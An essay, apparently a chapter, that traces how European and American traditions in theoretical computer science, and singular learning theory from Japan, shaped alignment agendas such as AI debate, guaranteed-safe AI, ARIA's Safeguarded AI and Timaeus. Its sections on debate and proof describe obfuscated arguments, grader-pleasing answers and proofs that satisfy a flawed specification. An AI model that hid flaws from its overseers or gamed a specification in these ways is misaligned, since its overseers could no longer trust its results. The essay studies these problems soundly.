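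Yuri Gurevich, a logician at the University of Michigan, spent the autumn of 1992 visiting West European research centres. He reported in *Logic Activities in Europe* (1994) that American theorists worked mainly on complexity theory, and that their two leading conferences, STOC and FOCS, were largely about it. Europeans put much more effort into what he called formal methods. These include languages for stating exactly what a program should do, theories of what programs mean, and ways of proving that a program meets its specification.

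Gurevich thought you could probably count the reputable complexity theorists in France or Britain on your fingers. Edinburgh had a huge seminar on formal methods and a tiny one on complexity. He spoke at both, which his hosts told him almost never happened. By early 1991, 33 British universities and polytechnics taught undergraduates Z, a language for writing specifications in terms of sets. But Europe hardly had a single tradition. Z was virtually unknown in France, even in Paris, where its French originator, Jean-Raymond Abrial, lived.

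The two kinds of theory got their nicknames from a reference work edited by the Dutch computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen. *Handbook of Theoretical Computer Science, Volume A* (1990) covers algorithms and complexity, including a long catalogue of complexity classes. *Handbook of Theoretical Computer Science, Volume B* (1990) covers formal models and semantics, with chapters on automata, type systems and functional programming. The contributors didn't divide exactly by continent, since Paul Vitányi of Amsterdam co-wrote a chapter of Volume A and John Mitchell of Stanford wrote one for Volume B.

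Each side thought the other was impractical. Gurevich met Americans who dismissed European computer science as irrelevant "pure logic", and a French computer scientist who told him that complexity theory was irrelevant pure mathematics. This is a bit like Duhem's wartime comparisons, which usually credited the writer's own country with good judgment.

### Conferences, grants and labels

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, blamed conferences for the American side of the split. According to his *Why Doesn't ACM Have a SIG for Theoretical Computer Science?* (2015), STOC and FOCS published a good deal of Volume B work in the 1970s. In the 1980s the field outgrew these two short annual meetings, and researchers set up separate conferences for some topics. STOC and FOCS then became narrower, and Americans came to define theory by what they accepted. Vardi adds in *On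 the Two Sides of the Atlantic in Logic and Computation* (2016) that the main European conference handled the same growth by splitting into parallel tracks, which kept both kinds of theory at the same meeting.

If Vardi is right, a decision about scheduling helped create what looks like a national style. But the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich replied under Vardi's 2015 essay that the split was already clear when he began attending in 1983, and that most of the audience avoided the one or two sessions on the theory of programming. Goldreich thought fields divide when researchers lose interest in each other's problems, and that organisations only split afterwards. Dijkstra's letter also predates the new conferences, although he wrote about attitudes to programming in general. The conferences probably reinforced a difference that already existed.

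Lance Fortnow, an American complexity theorist, rejected Vardi's premise. In *What is Theoretical Computer Science?* (2015), he argued that "theoretical computer science" has different meanings in the United States and Europe, and that neither is wrong. Americans do plenty of Volume B work, as he had noted in *Theory A and Theory B* (2003), but they call it logic or programming languages. He also described differences within Europe, placing Britain and France mostly on the Volume B side and the Netherlands and Germany in both.

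Fortnow attributed the different meanings to how few people crossed the Atlantic for graduate school or jobs, and how slowly papers travelled before the web. Career paths and funding also kept the groups apart. Gurevich noticed that the best European doctoral students often stayed at their home institution, which created strong local schools, while the best American ones usually had to leave. The European Community's ESPRIT grants required partners from several countries, and some funded projects on logic and types, so formal methods spread more easily across Europe than across the Atlantic.

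Hiring, grants and conferences explain the pattern well enough without the broader theory, suggested by one anonymous reader of Fortnow's post, that Europeans like logic because of feudalism and Americans like algorithms because they have only known capitalism. If these are the causes, the pattern should fade as people and papers move more freely, and by 2016 Vardi thought the transatlantic divide mattered less than it used to.

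### How debate works

Debate is the agenda with roots in Volume A. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each AI learns to win as often as possible. After training, people can usually ask for an answer without the debate.

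Suppose a company wants to know whether there is a day next year when all its staff are free. It has 100 employees and 250 working days, so the complete diary has 25,000 entries. In logical notation the claim is

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(x,y)$$

which means that there exists a day x such that, for all employees y, y is free on x. Alice, who argues that the claim is true, names a day. Bob, who argues that it is false, names an employee. The judge looks up that one employee on that one day.

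If the claim is true, Alice can name a day that works, and Bob has no winning reply. If it is false, every day has at least one person who is busy, so Bob can name one for whichever day Alice picks. The side that is right therefore wins, and the judge reads only one of the 25,000 entries.

Alice's move corresponds to "there exists" and Bob's to "for all". A longer debate can settle claims with more of these phrases. For instance, if the company allows substitutes, the claim becomes "there is a day such that, for every employee, there is someone who is free to stand in". Alice then gets a second move to name the substitute.

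Complexity theorists classify problems by how many such alternations they need. They call a judge fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square.

| Moves | Form of the claim | Problems a fast judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H | P, which the judge can solve alone |
| 1 | ∃x H | NP, where the judge can check a proposed solution |
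| 2 | ∃x ∀y H | Σ₂P, the next level up |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out who wins many board games with perfect play. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debaters will reach the correct answer.

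The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake, and that the question has a precise definition. Human judges get tired and have prejudices, and nobody has written "is this plan safe?" as a logical formula. Irving and colleagues called the results "analogies only" and said that debate depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

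They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The experiment weakened the judge simply by hiding most of the picture, so it is only modest evidence about complicated arguments in words.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Counting primes shows both what debate can do and where it fails. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims 169. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and since the true counts are 95 and 73, at least one of her counts is wrong. Bob points to a half she got wrong, and Alice has to split that half and count again. After about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

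This only works if Bob knows which half is wrong. Suppose the question is whether a huge number N is prime, and N is actually the product of two huge primes. Alice lies and says it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor of N. A quick test can prove that N isn't prime without finding its factors, so Bob knows that one of these claims is false. But finding out which one would require factoring N, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Beth Barnes described this trick, called an obfuscated argument, in 2020, after people had produced such arguments in debate experiments.

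*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presented a version of debate in which an honest debater with limited computing power can win. But the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining completely why every part works.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the short arguments of the original. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one as before. Alice then has to pick one and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, she earns more the further off he is.

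Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. She therefore gains little by hiding flaws that she can't find herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this in general without much more computing power than Alice, as long as she makes only a few claims at a time. Their bound on the computing power he needs contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims. The factor is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten.

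An honest Alice can also lose, because Bob can doubt everything. To rule this out, her argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If ten of the 40 are overturned at random, each has a one in four chance of being overturned, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right is far less stable. If one random step is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the argument is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

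Although the method comes from complexity theory, it suits weighing evidence better than strict deduction, such as long mathematical proofs. This may be an advantage, since most questions about the safety of an AI system require weighing evidence. The method rejects honest arguments that aren't stable enough, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake.

### A model, a specification and a proof

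The guaranteed-safe AI agenda has roots in Volume B. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round the precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

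Their proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

For a delivery robot at a pedestrian crossing, the world model would include how quickly the robot can brake and where a pedestrian might be a second from now. The specification might require the chance of hitting anyone to stay below one in a billion per crossing. The robot's software could be a neural network that no one can interpret. Before the robot moves, the verifier must receive a valid proof that the planned movement meets the specification. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller stops the robot.

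Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that world models should allow a range of human behaviour and that the proof should cover all of it. The robot's model might let pedestrians move in any direction at up to three metres a second. The robot would then be safe around people who behave erratically, but it would often have to wait.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" allows weaker guarantees where a full proof isn't feasible, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. It also ranks ways of building each part of the framework by how much safety they would provide. For specifications, the lowest level is having none, and the highest is a complete formal statement of everything people might want in every context.

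### Is the world too hard to specify?

Crossings are easier to model than most of what people ask of AI. A chatbot's advice can hurt someone through a long chain of events involving their health, family and finances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Critics can therefore argue that no world model will ever be accurate enough for the cases that matter most.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this objection. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for 1,000 steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. But the guarantee weakens quickly with time, falling to about 37% for 10,000 steps, and somebody has to justify the one in 10,000 figure.

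Their second reply is that an AI able to take over the world would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models of the world must be possible too. But the proposal needs a model that people can check. The AI's model might consist of billions of numbers that no person can read, much as a chess champion can win reliably without being able to write down how.

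The third reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. This is right, and a good reason to prefer a written model when two methods are otherwise equal, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of the assumptions in time. The proposal seems strongest for systems such as software, chips and power grids, because engineers already know how to describe them and their surroundings.

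### Safeguarded AI retreats to software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, has followed roughly this course. It launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with David Dalrymple as programme director and £59 million. Under the plan, mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A new organisation would receive £18 million to train AI systems to use the tools, and other teams would try out the resulting "gatekeeper" on applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped the results would help persuade the world to run powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

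In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial systems would soon be able to do most of what the new organisation was meant to develop, and he had come to think he would probably choose none of the applicants.

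Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. ARIA also dropped its planned second round of work on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page from mid-2026 explains that the original plan had assumed developers might keep the riskiest AI from the public, which turned out to be wrong. The revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time. The £18 million went to the tools, and the programme will end in late 2027.

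By December 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate team of attackers tried to break it. On its current programme page, ARIA describes the goal as making society more resilient. It has also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" funding area to one named "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

The programme survived a change of director, which is one sign of a lasting tradition. But what survived is mostly formal verification, which British universities were already teaching in 1992, before the first alignment organisations existed. The part specific to alignment, an AI behind a gatekeeper with a model of the outside world, has shrunk, largely because ARIA redesigned the programme twice in response to faster progress in AI.

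### Who devised the two agendas

The mathematics of both agendas fits the old division well, though the people and the money fit it less well. Debate rests on the theory of alternating quantifiers, which Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer, all working in the United States, set out in 1981. Safeguarded AI's tools rest on category theory, a very general mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. Vardi puts category theory at the far end of Volume B, with the meaning of programming languages.

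| | Debate | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Complexity theory (Volume A) | Logic, verification and category theory (Volume B) |
| Authors of the founding paper | Three researchers at OpenAI in San Francisco | 17 people, nine of them at American universities and three at British organisations |
| Government support | Britain, through the AI Security Institute | Britain, through ARIA |

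Debate, at least, began where the map predicts. Of the three people who proposed it, Paul Christiano is the most plausible link to the tradition, because he did his doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. Geoffrey Irving's doctorate at Stanford was on simulating physical objects, and Dario Amodei trained in physics and biophysics. But Christiano could have learned the quantifiers from any good textbook, so his doctorate is only suggestive evidence.

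Work on debate then moved to London with Irving, whose colleagues at DeepMind and the AI Security Institute had often trained in America too. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of DeepMind, who co-wrote the prover-estimator paper, earned their doctorates at Berkeley and Cornell respectively. American theory departments therefore contributed a good deal to London's strength in debate.

The July 2026 revision of the paper complicates even that, because there is a case for calling its correction either American or Chinese. Three newer co-authors, Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas, found and fixed an error in the earlier version's main theorem. Chen had been an undergraduate at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in a programme founded by the complexity theorist Andrew Yao, who had spent most of his career in America.

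Irving has since left the institute and returned to the Bay Area, citing family reasons in *Reflections on AISI*. He once assumed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, but now calls this "a bad take". He thinks groupthink and access to large models draw company researchers towards a narrow set of strategies. His new non-profit, Resolution, has its main office in Berkeley and hopes to raise $100–150 million at first. Its founders include two others from the institute's alignment team and several people from Timaeus, which works on the theory of how neural networks learn.

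Irving's departure will help show whether debate research in Britain depends on its founder or on the institution. The AI Security Institute's alignment team ran a £30 million grant programme, the Alignment Project, and some of the people it paid will presumably go on working there.

Guaranteed-safe AI fits the map worse. None of the paper's 17 authors listed a university on the European mainland. The paper names seven earlier proposals as central examples of the approach. Five came from people in the United States, and the other two came from Dalrymple in Britain and Yoshua Bengio in Canada. Several of the American authors, including Clark Barrett at Stanford, Sanjit Seshia at Berkeley and Jeannette Wing at Columbia, are well-known specialists in specification and verification. Fortnow's point about labels applies here, because the United States had a strong Volume B community all along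 that outsiders could miss if they looked only at conferences with "theory" in their names.

British universities had taught formal specification for decades, which gave ARIA plenty of potential applicants. But Britain funded this agenda because ARIA lets its programme directors design their own programmes, and it chose Dalrymple, who had studied at MIT and had spent years on this idea. The British government modelled ARIA on America's DARPA. ARIA's next chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led the agenda's best precedent, HACMS, a DARPA programme that put formally verified software on a helicopter and had hackers attack it. So the European-looking agenda has American authors and an American-style funder.

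### Why not France?

France looked like a more natural home for such an agenda. By 1992 researchers at Inria, the national computer science institute, were developing Coq, one of the best-known programs for checking proofs. People at Orsay University told Gurevich that the government had required bidders on a safety problem in the Paris Metro to supply formally verified solutions, and that Abrial had won. In a 2009 article, Xavier Leroy of Inria described a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. Ammann includes the article in her reading list for Safeguarded AI. She also mentions abstract interpretation, a way of proving facts about all possible runs of a program at once, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in France in the 1970s.

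France's best-known safety organisations have mostly worked on other things. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, teaches courses, advises policymakers and has built a benchmark for the filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government announced in January 2025, coordinates existing bodies, including Inria, the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory. Its main priorities are evaluation and security, which are close to those of the British and American institutes. Neither CeSIA nor INESIA seems to have started anything like Safeguarded AI.

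French researchers at Inria and the atomic energy commission, CEA, build verification tools for AI that can prove, for example, that no small change to an image will alter how a neural network classifies it. This is AI safety in the broad sense, and aircraft and train manufacturers have good reasons to want it. But the work concerns networks with narrow tasks, and the researchers rarely present it as a way to control systems more capable than people.

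A country can have the relevant mathematics, a high specialisation index in mathematical AI topics and the Bourbaki tradition, and still not produce a formal alignment agenda. What was missing was probably contact between the people who could write proofs and the people who worried about AI takeover, most of whom talked to each other in English in a few cities. Dijkstra observed in 1977 that AI research had never really caught on in European universities, which probably also made such an agenda less likely. Britain had both groups, and ARIA had a director who belonged to both.

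Still, French ideas reached the agenda through textbooks and software, just as Feynman diagrams reached a few Soviet physicists through publications. Counting agendas by country would leave out this French influence.

### When proofs become cheap

Verification used to be too slow for most purposes. Australian researchers spent about 20 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. A country with many people who could do such work had an advantage.

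In 2026 AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of several other major results. Resolution's founders cite the Erdős result as a sign that automated alignment research may now be possible, though they aren't confident that it will work in time.

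Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a machine-checked proof. The AI can search for a proof by any method, but it must write every step in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel accepts only steps that follow from the axioms and earlier steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines. Tests are easier to fake, because a program can pass them and still be wrong in every other case, whereas a proof has to cover all cases.

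But the kernel can accept a valid proof of a theorem that isn't the one people wanted. Suppose a specification requires only that a sorting program output a list in increasing order. A program that always outputs an empty list satisfies this, and an AI could prove it in a moment. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Programmers have long known about this trap, but nobody has a list of such traps for the specification "the AI system does not deceive its users".

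Gurevich worried about this in 1992, citing the Mariner 1 spacecraft, whose launch failed because of one wrong character in the specification of a control program. He also distinguished ordinary mathematical proofs, which communicate an idea, from "pedantic" ones, which spell out every case for a computer. He wanted people to find the first kind and then convert it into the second. AI can now do much of both. Ammann expects that as proving scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so Safeguarded AI spends part of its money helping people write and check these.

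Prover-estimator debate has already run into the problem. The error in the first version came from the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities where the corrected one uses the plain probability of each claim. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty proof, but somebody still had to find a definition that captured the idea and was strong enough to prove the theorem. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It says that people learn this judgment through long experience and close mentoring, and that AI doesn't yet match the best researchers at it.

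If that is right, easier proofs reduce a formal tradition's advantage in proving skill but not its advantage in judging what to define and prove. Any group with access to a good model can now get the proving skill that took Inria or Cambridge decades to build. People still learn that judgment mainly from one another, and Servos thought it was what research schools taught best. A small school with good judgment and plenty of computing power could therefore matter more than before. This advantage may not last, since Resolution itself aims to teach models this kind of judgment.

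Countries might also begin to differ in what their specifications require. Ammann points out that a specification includes choices about how much risk is acceptable and whose preferences count, and wants the people affected to have a say in those choices. Regulators in Paris and Washington could run the same proof checker on the same AI system and still disagree about whether a one in a million chance of a serious accident is low enough.

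## Learning theories that entered alignment from Japan, Australia, Israel and Russia

Debate and guaranteed-safe AI are based on mathematics that students near the founding hubs could learn at their own universities. Some other theories came from farther away. Singular learning theory developed around the work of one statistician in Tokyo and entered alignment through Melbourne. Algorithmic information theory began in both the United States and the Soviet Union, and alignment researchers know it mainly through an ideal agent that a German physicist devised in Switzerland. Vanessa Kosoy developed her learning-theoretic agenda in Israel. Few people brought these theories into alignment, so we can name most of them and ask what each contributed.

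### Models with redundant parameters

When a scientist fits a straight line to data, one slope and one height fit best. Classical statistics relies on there being a single best fit, but in a neural network, many parameter settings can produce identical behaviour. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then multiply the result by b. If the correct output is always zero, the network is correct whenever either a or b is zero, whatever the value of the other.

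Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, calls such models singular. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, argues that almost all models that extract hidden structure from data are singular. Watanabe's approach is to measure how much room the good settings take up. The volume of settings whose error is below a small number ε shrinks, as ε does, in proportion to

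$$\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the room runs out as the tolerance tightens. The multiplicity m, a whole number, makes a smaller correction. Both then appear in the theory's main result, a formula for a model's free energy:

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

Here n is the number of data points, and L is the average loss per data point at the best setting. F is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the model gives to the data across all its settings, so lower is better. The formula leaves out terms that stay bounded as n grows. In a classical model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1, so every parameter adds equally to the model's complexity. In a singular model λ is normally smaller than d/2, so counting parameters overstates the complexity.

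Two models, each with parameters a and b, show the difference. The first has error a² + b². Its settings with error below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The second has error a²b², as in the tiny network. Its settings with error below ε form a cross along the two axes. Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

| Error | Area with error below 0.0001 | λ | m | Cost beyond nL for a million data points |
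|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 | 13.8 |
| a²b² | 0.22 | ½ | 2 | 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 |

The second model is effectively simpler, although it has just as many parameters. If both fitted the data equally well, a Bayesian who began undecided would favour it by about 14,000 to one (ignoring the bounded terms).

### What this has to do with alignment

A network may be able to learn either of two solutions that do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. One might produce honest answers, and the other answers that graders like. According to *Patterning* (2026), Bayesian inference gives more probability to the solution with the lower learning coefficient (λ). If real training has a similar bias, measuring λ could help predict which solution a network will learn.

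The preference can also change suddenly. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50. With 100,000 data points, A has the lower free energy (about 10,215 against 10,576). With a million, B's is lower by about 450. The preference switches at roughly 530,000 data points. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, warns that such jumps make it hard to tell whether training is going wrong. He adds that a parameter in a singular model has no fixed role, so inspecting the parameters can't show whether the model learned what its designer intended.

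### Hironaka, Sato and Kyoto

Most loss functions are much messier than these two. To find λ, Watanabe uses Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities, which guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the error, near any point, into a simple product of powers. For a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv turns the error into u²(1 + v²), and small areas scale with u. If the error behaves like u²ᵏ and areas scale like uʰ, that coordinate gives the value (h + 1)/2k, and λ is the smallest such value. For a² + b², h and k are both 1, so λ = 1. The error a²b² is already a product. Each coordinate has h = 0 and k = 1, so λ = ½, and m = 2 because both coordinates give that value.

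Hironaka was Japanese, but his theorem drew on more than one national tradition. He took his doctorate at Harvard under Zariski, who came from the Italian school. Zariski had worked on resolving singularities for years and proved the result in low dimensions. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *We Bid Farewell to Heisuke Hironaka* notes that Hironaka won the Fields Medal in 1970, partly for this work. He lectured to students in Kyoto while a professor at Harvard, then held a chair at Kyoto's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences from 1975 to 1988, according to IHES's *Professor Heisuke Hironaka and RIMS*.

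Watanabe also uses a function whose largest pole is −λ. He credits it to Israel Gelfand, who worked in Moscow. Mathematicians study that function with a polynomial named after Gelfand's student Joseph Bernstein and Mikio Sato of Kyoto. NII, which runs Japan's register of publicly funded research, lists Hironaka's resolution and Sato's b-function among the keywords of Watanabe's projects.

Watanabe had studied mathematics at Kyoto University before he turned to neural networks, and he dedicated the 2024 review to Huzihiro Araki, a mathematical physicist who had taught there. We can therefore identify a specific institution, the people it brought together, and a plausible way for the tools to reach Watanabe. For most alignment agendas, the evidence of a national tradition is weaker.

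This still doesn't show that the theory could only have been developed in Japan. Hironaka published in English, and by about 1970 Michael Atiyah in Britain and Bernstein in Moscow had applied his theorem to closely related integrals. Many mathematicians could have tried it on statistics, but Watanabe did so only at the end of the century. Perhaps his time in Kyoto prepared him unusually well, or he may have been one of very few people anywhere who cared about both neural networks and singularities.

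### How the theory reached Melbourne

Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that the Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws had convinced him that deep learning contained some real science. He opened Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), decided that it couldn't possibly be true, and put it away. When he came back to it, he says, the people working on the theory were Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan.

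Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London, then wrote to ask what the theory could offer alignment. Murfet missed the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. The alignment research he found easiest to follow as a mathematician, such as Kosoy's, seemed to have little to do with statistics. He changed his mind after reading more about the problem and talking to his former student Matthew Farrugia-Roberts.

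Murfet came to think that good behaviour might be fragile when a model learns it from examples. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain a great deal of the data, and a network may learn them more deeply than the behaviour its developers add at the end of training. If circumstances change, the model could keep its capabilities but lose its good behaviour. In 2023 he outlined developmental interpretability, a way to find the moments in training when a network acquires new structure.

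Other people quickly built an organisation around this. *Announcing Timaeus* lists its core team as Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet, and two physics graduates from Amsterdam, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden. Timaeus started with a $142,000 grant through the website Manifund, and one of its two advisers was David Dalrymple, who later worked on Safeguarded AI. Supporters of the theory planned meetings in Berkeley, Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford between June and November 2023. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists ten or more staff and $700,050 in announced funding for 2023–24. MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* says that Murfet left the university in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus.

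Timaeus also gave Murfet's students a way to stay in the field after their studies. Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll* describes a student who wrote a master's thesis on the theory in Melbourne in 2021, worked independently on a private grant, and now has a post in Australia that Timaeus helps fund. Without that money, he might well have needed a job in another field.

Zariski had kept the Italian school's problems and replaced its methods, whereas Murfet kept Watanabe's method, which statisticians mainly use to choose between models, and applied it to a problem from Berkeley. He learned the method largely from a book, while most physicists learned Feynman's diagrams from someone who already used them. Rigorous mathematics is probably easier to learn from print than an improvised way of calculating. Work by Murfet's group has since had some influence in Japan, where Watanabe's 2024 review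 cites it in a section on alignment.

### Tests on language models

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large language model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) is still working out upper limits for networks with three layers. Researchers therefore estimate it by making many random changes to the trained parameters and seeing how much the loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the formula for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models:

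$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,(\bar{L} - L^{*})$$

L* is the loss at the trained parameters, and L̄ is the average loss after the changes. A common choice for β is 1/log n. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.002 gives an estimate of about 145. A low estimate means many nearby parameter settings work almost as well.

The estimates are easiest to check on deep linear networks, which only multiply and add. A theorem by the Japanese mathematician Miki Aoyagi gives the exact values for these networks, and *From Global to Local* (2025) uses it as a benchmark. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) tested a small network of another kind and found that the estimates stabilized for the whole network and for large blocks of it, but not for single directions.

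In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a harder test on Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers released 154 snapshots of its training. They asked it to close nested brackets. They first used experiments that didn't rely on the theory to identify 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit for this task. Removing the signal that tracks open brackets, for instance, cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random signals of the same size had little effect. They then checked whether the geometry around each component agreed with its importance.

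At the end of training, the estimated learning coefficient agreed fairly well with a component's importance: the correlation was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. In more natural text with brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also tracked each component's curvature, or how steeply the loss rises around the trained parameters, during training. Changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance, but the median was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own importance with that of the typical component. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend across the whole model, which limits what we can learn from curvature about a particular component.

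They also found that the usual estimator moved the model's weights by several times their own size, which changed predictions it was supposed to preserve. When they held the weights tightly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the starting assumptions.

When Ji and colleagues kept the changes small, nearly all of the estimate came from ordinary curvature, and at one setting everything else added about 0.03%. Statisticians have measured curvature with Fisher information since the 1920s, so this tool may not need Hironaka's theorem. The flat directions it detects are still the redundancy that Watanabe described, and other models may have more complicated singularities. But the result is a reason not to assume that a practical tool depends on the deep mathematics that inspired it.

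### Does the theory describe real training?

Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner that weighs every possible setting against the data, but engineers train a network by starting at one setting and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the loss. In the forum dialogue *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, one participant concedes that the theory offers no good way to describe the training process, "only the addition of data". A network could get stuck in a solution that a Bayesian learner would have abandoned.

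Murfet accepts that the bounded terms the formula omits could also affect which solution is favored at the amounts of data used in experiments. These terms could outweigh the log log n term particularly easily, since it is only 2.6 for a million data points.

Timaeus's founders acknowledged another weakness, which was that researchers didn't know how common sudden transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment. If dangerous traits develop gradually, watching for jumps will miss them. *Timaeus's First Four Months* reported that experiments had significantly reduced these doubts. Since then, researchers have used the learning coefficient to mark stages of learning in small transformers and estimated it in models with up to nine billion parameters. These results are useful, but I would be more convinced if the method predicted a dangerous trait before ordinary tests found it.

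### Solomonoff and Kolmogorov

Algorithmic information theory measures the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't.

Ray Solomonoff, an American who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence, published a general method of prediction in 1960 and a fuller account in 1964. Suppose a machine has received the digits 01010101 and compares only two programs that could have produced them. One is 20 bits long and prints alternating digits forever. The other is 25 bits long and switches to all ones after eight digits. Solomonoff gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so the shorter one gets 32 times the weight. The machine then gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, that the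 next digit is 0. The full method does this with every possible program.

Andrei Kolmogorov reached the same measure in Moscow while trying to define what makes a single string of digits random, and published it in 1965. Gregory Chaitin, a student in New York, was also arriving at it. When Kolmogorov learned of Solomonoff's earlier work, he acknowledged its priority.

Solomonoff and Kolmogorov independently thought of measuring simplicity with programs, so neither an American nor a Soviet education was necessary for the idea. This weakens a national explanation. Both could draw on earlier work that crossed borders easily, above all Alan Turing's 1936 description of a universal computer. Once mathematicians everywhere had that description, somebody was likely to have the idea.

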